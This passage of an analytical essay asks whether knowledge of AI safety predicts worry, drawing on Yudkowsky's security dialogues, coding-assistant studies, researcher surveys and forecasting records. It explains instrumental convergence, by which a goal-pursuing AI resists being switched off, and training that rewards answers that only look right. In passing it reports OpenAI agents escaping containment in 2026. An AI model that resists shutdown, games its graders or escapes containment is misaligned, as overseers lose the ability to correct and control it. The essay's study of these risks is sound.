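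Coral also explains why a system can pass every ordinary test and still be unsafe. A program that takes one kilobyte of data has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one quickly. She says the search for unusual results is what matters, not the attacker's hostility. A highly capable AI would also search for ways to achieve whatever it was pursuing.

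Yudkowsky gives the example of a conversation he had about how to stop an AI from improving itself too far overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought such fast progress unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the design should not depend on that guess, and that the system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer has checked it.

The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, addresses the claim about builders more directly. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its founder, Mr. Topaz, is a talented engineer who fears that a rival will get to market first. When Amber asks whether someone could trick the drones into handing over money, he replies that of course nobody will program them to do that. Coral thinks his case is hopeless. She says skill at security is separate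 from intelligence and programming ability, and people who lack it can't tell a real expert from someone who sounds serious. Even a good adviser would have to win an argument with Topaz over every precaution.

Topaz is a fictional founder, so he illustrates Yudkowsky's view without showing how common such founders are. One reader described a medical equipment company that did better than Coral would predict. It sent a loyal employee to security conferences and training for several years, until he could judge which experts to hire. Another reader asked whether lax security is often reasonable, since banks can refund the small share of money they lose to fraud. That defense works only if the losses can be absorbed, and Yudkowsky worries about a failure that nobody could recover from.

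### Does an AI system have an adversary?

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* rejects the comparison between ciphers and AI systems mainly because ciphers have attackers, while an AI system in training may not. A defense that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time will keep doing so, because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it. Users do attack chatbots with clever prompts, but the chatbots don't help them. The post accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, and concludes that developers should focus on never creating one.

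Defenders of the analogy reply that keeping a smarter-than-human AI from becoming an adversary is the difficult part. According to Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, this strains designers in much the same way as facing an adversary, because the AI may find ways of pursuing its goal that they never foresaw. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* adds that a false assumption can make training work against the designer. Suppose developers assume that the people who grade an AI's answers will notice every error. If the graders miss some, training will reward answers that only look right, and a more capable system will find more of them, so a less capable one would have been safer.

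The objection matters to the argument about failed searches because d depends on whether anyone or anything is looking for a system's flaws. If not, ordinary testing catches most of the flaws that matter, since the ones users often run into are also the ones testers often run into. Then d is high, and builders can reasonably trust a clean result. If a capable system or its users will search for rare flaws, d is much lower for the same tests. The post dates from 2023, before OpenAI's agents got past their containment in 2026, but the two sides still disagree about how often training will produce systems that work against their developers.

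### Programmers who use AI assistants

Studies of programmers show more directly how people check work for flaws, in this case code that an AI helped to write. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. They gave 33 of them, chosen at random, access to an early OpenAI coding model.

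| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting a message | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Limiting access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task gave mixed results. On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote insecure code also trusted the assistant more. One participant tested whether the assistant's message-signing code worked and submitted it when it passed, but the tests could not have revealed that the signing method was insecure.

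The evidence on security is fragile because the group without AI had only 14 people. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and allowed for differences in background, the gap between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Later work has not confirmed that AI makes code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build a small website with user accounts. They scored the working solutions from 0 to 5 for security. Developers without AI averaged 1.81, those with the free version of Google's Gemini 2.07, and those with the paid version 2.26. The differences could be due to chance, but they are the opposite of the earlier result. Two other experiments that Jost and colleagues review also found little or no harm from AI, and one found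 a benefit on a harder task.

Developers with more programming experience wrote somewhat more secure code, but those who reported security experience or felt more capable of writing secure software did not. Although all had instructions to pay attention to security, about 95 percent of the working solutions were vulnerable to a common attack that tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request. One developer admitted to trusting Gemini's code because they knew too little about security to tell whether it was insecure.

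The finding about misplaced confidence has held up better. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks with and without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. They knew the researchers would assess security, but none wrote a fully secure solution, and many didn't realize theirs was insecure. Copilot did help them write working code, which may add to the problem because working code looks finished. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 engineers, also found that assistants tend to produce plausible code with security gaps unless someone explicitly asks them to close them.

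None of these studies shows that the least knowledgeable programmers are the most confident.

### What outside review can and cannot settle

An outside reviewer can catch flaws that the designer would never think of. Suppose a design is as likely to be sound as flawed, and the designer's search would catch 20 percent of flaws. If that search finds nothing, the probability that the design is sound is 0.56. If a reviewer who would catch 60 percent of the remaining flaws also finds nothing, the probability rises to 0.76. It stays at 0.56 if the reviewer shares all the designer's assumptions and misses the same flaws. Reviewers also have less reason to hope that the design works, and in cryptography they can build a reputation by breaking it. Outside testers have broken a number of published defenses for AI models that had seemed sound to their designers.

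AI may make such reviews much stronger. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier wrote that AI models are now very good at analyzing software. He expects a more dangerous period while organizations adapt, but thinks defenders will eventually gain more than attackers. A less informed builder could then run a strong search for flaws without being skilled at finding them, though someone would still have to decide which reported flaws to take seriously. When a reader of the second dialogue suggested paying strangers to break the drones, another replied that companies often refuse to pay for bugs that look unimportant to the person in charge.

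Review also takes time, as it did with SIKE, and a company that fears a rival may not wait for it. Review works best when a reviewer can prove the designer wrong, as a codebreaker does by forging a signature. A reviewer who thinks that an AI system will become dangerous once it is more capable may have no safe way to demonstrate this, so a builder who disagrees can continue developing it.

No one knows how good reviewers are at finding the flaws that would matter in a highly capable AI. If a design had a 50% chance of being sound before review, its chance after a clean review could be anywhere from 50%, if the reviewers would have missed every serious flaw, to nearly 100%, if they would have caught almost all of them.

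## What AI researchers' knowledge of safety predicts about their views

Most of the evidence so far comes from students, programmers, doctors and codebreakers. Surveys of AI researchers bear more directly on the claim about builders. In one of them, respondents reported both how much they knew about AI safety and how worried they were.

### Field's survey

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.) About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. Most people on the mailing list had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field had also joined.

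Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The options were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The table shows how many chose one of the first two for each safety term.

| AI safety term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | The challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
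| Scalable oversight | Ways to control and evaluate AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Nobody was this unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms, and only 2 percent were this unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The figure was a little over 40 percent for each of the two more specialized machine learning terms.

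Instrumental convergence is one of the main reasons some researchers expect capable AI systems to resist control. Whether a system's goal is to design better batteries or to win at chess, it would be more likely to succeed with more computing power, and it could not succeed if somebody switched it off. A system that planned well enough to work this out would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody had given it a wish to survive. The argument applies only to systems that pursue goals, and one of Field's respondents objected that current language models have no objectives of their own. A researcher can therefore understand instrumental convergence and still doubt that it applies to the systems companies are building.

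Field's abstract understates how familiar the respondents were with instrumental convergence. It gives 21 percent as the share of experts who had heard of the concept, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16 percent or so must have known a little, and some of the remaining 63 percent had at least heard of it.

These ratings measure vocabulary better than understanding. Of the respondents, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. That is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so many people accepted the idea without knowing its name. Others may have recognized the name without being able to explain the idea, much as people in Atir's experiments claimed to know invented financial terms. Field included no invented terms and did not ask anyone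 to explain a real one.

### Tools and agents

Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers formed two clusters of beliefs:

- People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a badly behaved system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They tended to want more capable AI sooner and to know fewer of the safety terms.
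- People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They tended to favor caution, to know more of the safety terms and to work in AI safety.

The same correlations would appear if researchers' opinions were spread evenly between the two extremes, so these clusters of beliefs do not show that researchers divide into two camps. Many researchers also held beliefs from both clusters. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least about 20 percent must have agreed with both.

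The differences between professions were large:

| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always switch off a badly behaved AI | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

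Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example), which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. Their averages are therefore weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

The last row suggests another reason for the difference in worry. Someone can think AGI would be very dangerous and still expect no catastrophe, because they doubt that current methods will produce it. Field's questions do not separate beliefs about whether a capable system would be safe from beliefs about whether anyone will build one soon. Across all respondents, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

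### How closely familiarity and worry go together

People who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Familiarity with the term accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers (the square of the correlation). If all 111 people answered both questions, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.4 and −0.05.

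Field compared researchers' familiarity with four safety terms to their agreement with nine statements, which gives 36 possible correlations. About two of these would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance if familiarity had nothing to do with belief. Several of the links that Field found point the same way, which makes chance a less likely explanation for all of them.

The largest difference was over switching AI off. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off their AI systems, compared with 41 percent of everyone else. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence. Among people who knew that concept well or fairly well, 29 percent thought future systems would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the others.

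These percentages are based on few people. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement about switching AI off. The seven safety researchers probably all knew the term, and their average answer of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. Without them, about four of the remaining 19 agreed, or 21 percent. That is still half the rate among people who knew less, but it would change a lot if a couple of people had answered differently.

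The choice of terms also makes a link between knowledge and worry more likely to appear. Researchers concerned about AI risk developed much of this vocabulary, and Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition". People usually learn such terms by reading writers who are convinced of the danger. A fairer test would also cover the best arguments against the danger, such as the claim that training doesn't produce anything like a hostile codebreaker. Someone who knew the arguments on both sides would be better informed than someone who knew all four of Field's terms but none of the objections.

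### Readings that changed few minds

Only one part of Field's survey tested whether information changes people's views. Field assigned each respondent at random to one of four short readings and asked for their agreement with the nine statements again afterwards. Three of the readings warned about dangerous technology:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarizing fears about alignment
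- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mostly with other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher

The fourth, used for comparison, was a *Wired* news article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or human extinction.

Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect. They rated Russell's excerpt most favorably. Some rejected their reading for reasons that had little to do with ignorance of AI safety. One complained that the text extrapolated a trend, and pointed out that the same method applied to computer chips would eventually predict impossibly small transistors.

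This counts against the idea that researchers are calm only because nobody has shown them the argument, but not by much. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people each group needs for a good chance (80 percent) of detecting a difference:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

With 22 people per group, the smallest difference the comparison could reliably detect is about 0.85 standard deviations (d), or about one full point on the five-point scale. Field could detect somewhat smaller changes by comparing each person's answers before and after, but would still have missed modest ones. The readings also took less than five minutes, and few people change their view of their own field in that time, whether or not that view is right.

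### A larger survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest survey with relevant data. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues responded, about 15 percent of those contacted. The survey included a question about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but it did not test their knowledge of safety.

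The answers ranged from "very little" to "a great deal". The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, gives the examples attached to each option. "A little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, while "a lot" meant that the person had thought about it enough to have their own views. Only about one in ten respondents chose "a great deal", so most of those who had thought more about the subject had opinions on it but were not specialists.

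Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject gave a median of 9 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little or very little about it. This difference fits the claim, and the survey is much larger than Field's. But people can think about a subject for years without learning the evidence on it, so how much they have thought is only a rough measure of how much they know.

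The difference is also small when expressed as a chance of success. A researcher who puts the risk at 9 percent implies a 91 percent chance of avoiding that outcome, compared with 95 percent for one who puts it at 5 percent. A builder willing to go ahead at 95 percent would probably also go ahead at 91 percent. The researchers who had thought least about safety were not dismissive of the risk, since a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something like it would be alarming in any other industry.

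For another question, people had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity.

| Median probability | Thought more | Thought less |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

On this question, the two groups gave the same median probability of disaster, and those who had thought more gave a higher median probability of an extremely good result. Perhaps people who think more about such machines are more worried mainly because they expect someone to build them. If so, the gap should disappear when the question assumes that the machines exist. The question's wording could also explain the equal medians, and so could rounding. Many people answer such questions in multiples of five, so two groups can have the same median even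 if one is somewhat more worried.

A table elsewhere in the paper can't be right as printed, though it seems to show a much bigger gap. In the table, 71 percent of people who had thought more put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought less. That would put the first group's median above 10 percent, but its reported median for the same question is 5 percent. The 71 may have been swapped with the 41 listed for extremely good outcomes. Switching them back would remove the conflict and fit the 38 percent of all respondents who gave at least 10 percent. But the swap is a guess, so neither version of the table is safe to use as evidence.

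Small gaps in these surveys should also be interpreted cautiously, because how a question is asked can affect the results more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's format, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

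### Safety specialists and forecasters

If more knowledge makes people more worried, AI safety specialists should be among the most worried, and they are. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, polled people due to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100.

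That figure covers every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimates for AI alone. Some respondents also pointed out that humans could lose power without the future being bad. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent.

Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the middle half fell between 14 and 50 percent. They had read much the same literature, and many of them knew one another, so people with similar knowledge of AI safety can still reach very different estimates.

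The organizers warned that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it deserves their attention. A critic commenting on the results online said that the guest list favored one cluster of opinion within the field, and that attendees had received influential memos from people at its center. An organizer replied that the effect was real but smaller than the critic claimed, partly because many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

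The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Grace and colleagues, the superforecasters gave a median of 0.38 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3 percent. There were so few AI experts that the typical view among such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 10 percent.

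| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers who had thought little, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers who had thought a lot, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 9% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

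Estimates rise down the table, roughly in line with the attention people had paid to AI risk. Part of the increase comes from differences between the questions, since disempowerment is a broader outcome than extinction. The rest could mean that superforecasters know too little about AI, or that people who have spent years on a danger exaggerate it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions scored so far. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, while the experts had given 24.6 percent. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, to a gold-medal performance at the International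 Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

People who knew more about AI made better predictions about its progress, although they also underestimated it. If the superforecasters gave low estimates of risk partly because they expected AI to stay fairly weak, this result weakens that reason. It does not test their views on whether people can control capable systems.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, superforecasters did about as well as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual didn't beat a simple formula that extended current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and found that neither the optimists nor the pessimists had been more accurate. The next batch of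 questions, due in 2030, will include more about AI's effects on the economy.

### Knowledge as a result of worry

All these surveys recorded knowledge, or thought, at the same time as opinion. They therefore cannot show which came first. A person who is already worried about AI has a reason to read about its dangers, whereas someone who finds the idea silly will usually spend the time on something else. The difference between well-read and less well-read people has two parts:

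observed gap = change caused by learning + gap that existed before anyone learned

If researchers who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, that alone can explain why those who know more about it are more worried. Suppose 1,000 researchers have never studied AI safety. Two hundred put the risk at 20 percent and the other 800 put it at 4 percent. Half of the worried researchers then study the subject, but only one in twenty of the others do, and nobody changes their mind. The group that studied safety now has 100 worried members and 40 unworried ones, and its average estimate is about 15 percent, compared with about 6 percent for everyone else. A survey would find that people who know more about AI safety are much more worried, even though learning about it had no effect on their views.

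Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their own figures, noting that some people may think a lot about AI risk because it worries them. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the arguments. The data fit that explanation and the example above equally well.

Selection can also affect which arguments people hear. Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, argues in his 2023 essay *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for the danger, while no similar community has put the same effort into arguments against it. Someone whose first reaction is that the risk is one in a million is unlikely to spend a career explaining why. The strongest case for skepticism may therefore remain unwritten, and a newcomer who compares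 the arguments honestly will find the case for worry better developed.

Sempere and his colleagues compared this to religious apologetics. More people work full time on defending Christian doctrine than on refuting it, so a fair-minded reader could find that its defenders have an answer to every objection. Sempere and his colleagues acknowledged that the same can happen with a true theory, since defenders of evolution keep long lists of replies to creationists. An imbalance in the arguments is a reason to trust them less, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false.

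Sempere also thinks social pressure plays a part. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often become more worried, and he suspects their new friends influence them as much as better evidence does. These are one man's impressions, and he warns that he was partly reacting to the community as it was between 2016 and 2019. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent, higher than the median AI researcher's estimate, but thought estimates of 70 or 80 percent were probably wrong.

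People who build AI for a living face pressure in the other direction. They probably often hear from colleagues who find the work exciting and safe, and they could lose their jobs if they came to believe it is dangerous. Sempere's argument is about one community, but there is no obvious reason why only worried people would be selective about their information.

The link between knowledge and worry is also uncertain because of who chose to reply to the surveys. Field acknowledged that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If either knowledge or worry was enough to make people reply, the sample would have too few people with neither, and the link would look weaker than it is. If only people with both were keen to reply, it would look stronger. Nine out of ten people did not reply, so no one can tell which happened.

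Grace and colleagues did more to limit this problem in the larger survey. They paid respondents $50, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and compared people who replied with people who did not. Even so, industry researchers, who are the most likely to be builders, were only 61 percent as common among people who replied as among those who didn't. Among those who replied, academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability, 5 percent, for extinction or a similar outcome.

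### What worried people know about machine learning

In Field's survey, the safety researchers and the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did. A skeptic could use the same data to argue that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 55 percent of 671 AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research.

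The skeptic's argument has the same weakness as Field's, because people drawn to long-term questions may choose to learn less engineering. Two terms on Field's list are also poor tests of how well someone understands current AI. Logistic regression is so basic that nearly everyone knew it, and a person can understand today's leading systems very well without knowing much about Markov random fields, an older kind of probability model.

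Experience in AI research made little difference to worry in the larger survey. Of all respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 59 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56 percent of those with more than 10,000. The share was lower, at 48 percent, among those who had worked in their field for at least 20 years. Respondents who had thought more about AI's social impacts were slightly more worried.

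### What the public knows and fears

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, reported that AI experts were considerably more optimistic about AI's effects than American adults as a whole. If people who know less about AI were generally more optimistic about it, the survey would have found the opposite.

This is evidence against the broad claim that any kind of knowledge about AI makes people more cautious. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about knowledge of AI safety, because someone can be an expert on AI without having studied its dangers. People who expect AI to do good are also more likely to make a career of it, so the selection problem described earlier applies here too, except that it now adds optimists to the better-informed group.

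Concern about AI may not rise or fall steadily with knowledge of it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of American voters in which those who had tried AI were generally less worried about it than those who had not. The AI researchers in their own survey knew far more about AI than either group, but were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. People may worry less after a little experience with AI, then more again as they gain a lot, though the two surveys' questions were worded differently and neither survey followed the same people over time.

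*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies that measured what people actually knew about AI, in some studies with a 25-question test, and compared it with how willing they were to use it. People who knew less were more willing. In one study, students with lower scores were more inclined to use AI for their assignments. Most people who were asked to guess the result expected the opposite.

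Tully and colleagues attribute the result to people seeing AI as magical. When an AI system does something that seems to need a human quality, such as a sense of humor, people who don't know how it works are more likely to feel awe, which makes them want to use it. To people who know more, the same performance looks more like pattern matching. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, the relationship reversed, and people who knew more were keener to use AI.

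The less informed people were more willing to use AI even though they thought it was less capable and less ethical, and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. If builders are similar, a less informed team might go ahead recklessly without having a higher estimate of its chances. The finding is therefore not clear support for the claim that less informed builders overestimate their chances.

The finding about use may also be narrower than it looks. Researchers who later reanalyzed one of the seven studies found no significant link between people's knowledge and how often they used AI tools for text, after adjusting for age and other background differences. The link came mainly from other kinds of AI tools. This limits how far the result applies, because chatbots are the kind of AI most people now know best.

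### A study that could separate cause from selection

To find out whether learning about AI safety changes people's estimates, researchers would have to choose at random who learns about it. They could recruit machine learning engineers and researchers for a paid course without revealing its subject in advance. One group would spend several weeks studying the main known problems of AI safety and the best replies from people who think these problems are manageable. A second group would take an equally long course on an unrelated technical subject. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally worried at the start.

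Before and after their course, everyone would take a test in which they explained particular problems and the objections to them. Graders would not know which course a person had taken or how worried they were. The results would show whether the course had taught people anything, without counting optimism as ignorance.

The study would also need a more specific question than those in existing surveys, which ask about the risk from AI in general. Researchers could describe a highly capable system and a development plan, then ask participants how likely their own team would be to make that system safe. Everyone would assume that the system gets built, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive would not affect the answers. If ignorance raises builders' estimates, participants who took the safety course should lower their estimates relative to those who did not.

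By the same rule of thumb, the study would need 16 ÷ 0.04, or 400, people in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The final comparison would need to include people who dropped out, because those who found the safety course unconvincing might be the first to leave. The researchers should also ask everyone again a year later, when any effect of the teachers' enthusiasm would have had time to wear off.

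A third group could read only the arguments for danger, which is closer to how many people now learn about the subject. If this group's estimates fell much further than those of the group that also read the replies, that would support Sempere's suspicion that worried people have heard a partly one-sided case.

A cheaper study could follow new doctoral students for several years, recording their estimates before they had learned much about AI safety. If the students who later studied safety had been more worried from the start, selection would explain at least part of the gap. If they started with the same estimates as the other students and became more worried only after studying safety, learning would be a likelier cause, although new friends and colleagues could also have changed their minds.

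## How estimates of AI's difficulty have been revised

Nobody has run either study. But since the 1950s people have published estimates of how hard AI will be to build, and many of them later changed their minds. If people who know little about a problem tend to underestimate its difficulty, their estimates of that difficulty should mostly rise as they learn more.

### What a run of revisions can show

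A person who reasons well should expect the future changes in their estimate to average zero. Mathematicians call such an estimate a martingale. This lets an outsider criticize a forecaster without knowing the right answer. Suppose a builder estimates a 70 percent chance of a safe system, then lowers it to 60, 50, 40 and 30 percent over the next four years. Anyone watching would begin to expect the next cut, and would suspect that the original 70 percent was too high.

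A single run of downward revisions may just be bad luck, though. If each year's news is equally likely to raise or lower an estimate by ten points, one in sixteen rational builders will lower their estimate four years in a row.

Counting revisions can also mislead, because upward and downward revisions often differ in size. Suppose a builder has released a system and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is sound. If it is unsound, it has a 20 percent chance each year of causing an accident that exposes the flaw. One year without an accident should raise the builder's estimate to 83 percent, and five should raise it to 92 percent. The chance of five years without an accident is 87 percent, so a rational builder will usually raise the estimate five times in a row. These small rises are balanced by the 13 percent chance of an accident, which would take the estimate to zero.

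How far an estimate moves is a better guide than how often it moves. A rational person who gives something a probability of p has at most a p ÷ x chance of ever raising it to x. Someone who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10 percent therefore has at most a one in seven chance (10 ÷ 70) of one day putting it at 70 percent. If one person does so, they may have come across unlikely evidence. If a hundred people do so for unrelated reasons, their first estimates were almost certainly too low. But if all hundred reacted to the same news, their revisions are not much stronger evidence than one person's.

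In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) built a test of rational updating from how much a person's beliefs move in total. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and zero when a person is certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. For a rational person, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty.

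Their example is someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both will be heads.

| Result | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, then tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, then heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, then tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The uncertainty at the start is also 3/16 (0.25 × 0.75), and none remains at the end.

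Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who had updated their predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent more than they should have, so even practiced forecasters change their minds partly in response to noise. The test is good at detecting beliefs that swing back and forth, but Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift toward one answer, which is what the claim about AI builders predicts.

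They also proved that the method fails for predicted values, such as a date or a cost. Unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, a date has no fixed limits that would let an outsider tell whether a change is large. Any series of revised dates could come from a rational person facing the right kind of evidence.

A forecaster can rationally postpone the predicted date of AI every year. Suppose someone thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year and will take 20 years on average. If it has not arrived a year later, they should still expect it to take another 20 years. But a long enough wait is evidence against their estimate. If the estimate were right, there would be a 37 percent chance of still waiting after 20 years, but only a 5 percent chance after 60.

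### Early forecasts of capable AI

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They proposed that ten people spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the group could make a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems.

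The Dartmouth proposal promised less than solving AI in a summer, though people often retell it that way. Like any promise to a funder, it is also weak evidence of what the four men who wrote it believed.

In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, who had helped to write one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

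These forecasts show that people can be far too optimistic about a problem early on. They don't show that less informed people in a field are more optimistic, because hardly anyone in the 1960s knew more about AI than Simon and Minsky. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus knew much less about computers, and in 1965 he argued in a report for the RAND Corporation that the field would soon stall. He was closer to the truth about the next twenty years than Simon and Minsky were. But he was too sure of what machines could not do, and in 1967 he lost a chess game to a computer.

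For a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it between about 15 and 25 years after the prediction, which is near enough to interest a funder but so far off that few people will check whether the prediction was right. They also reported that experts gave much the same dates as amateurs, but AI Impacts later found an error in the analysis behind their comparisons.

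A forecaster who believed that AI was equally likely to arrive in any year would also have kept saying "20 years". By the 2010s, though, the field had been waiting for nearly 60 years, about as long as such a forecaster could wait before doubting that estimate.

### When the errors changed direction

More recently, AI researchers have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Grace and colleagues asked them similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The table shows the year by which each survey's combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do everything better and more cheaply than people.

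| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two. The surveys went to different people, so the figures show how opinion in the field changed, not how individuals revised their estimates. The 2023 respondents had also all seen the same new AI systems, so their thousands of answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands of independent ones.

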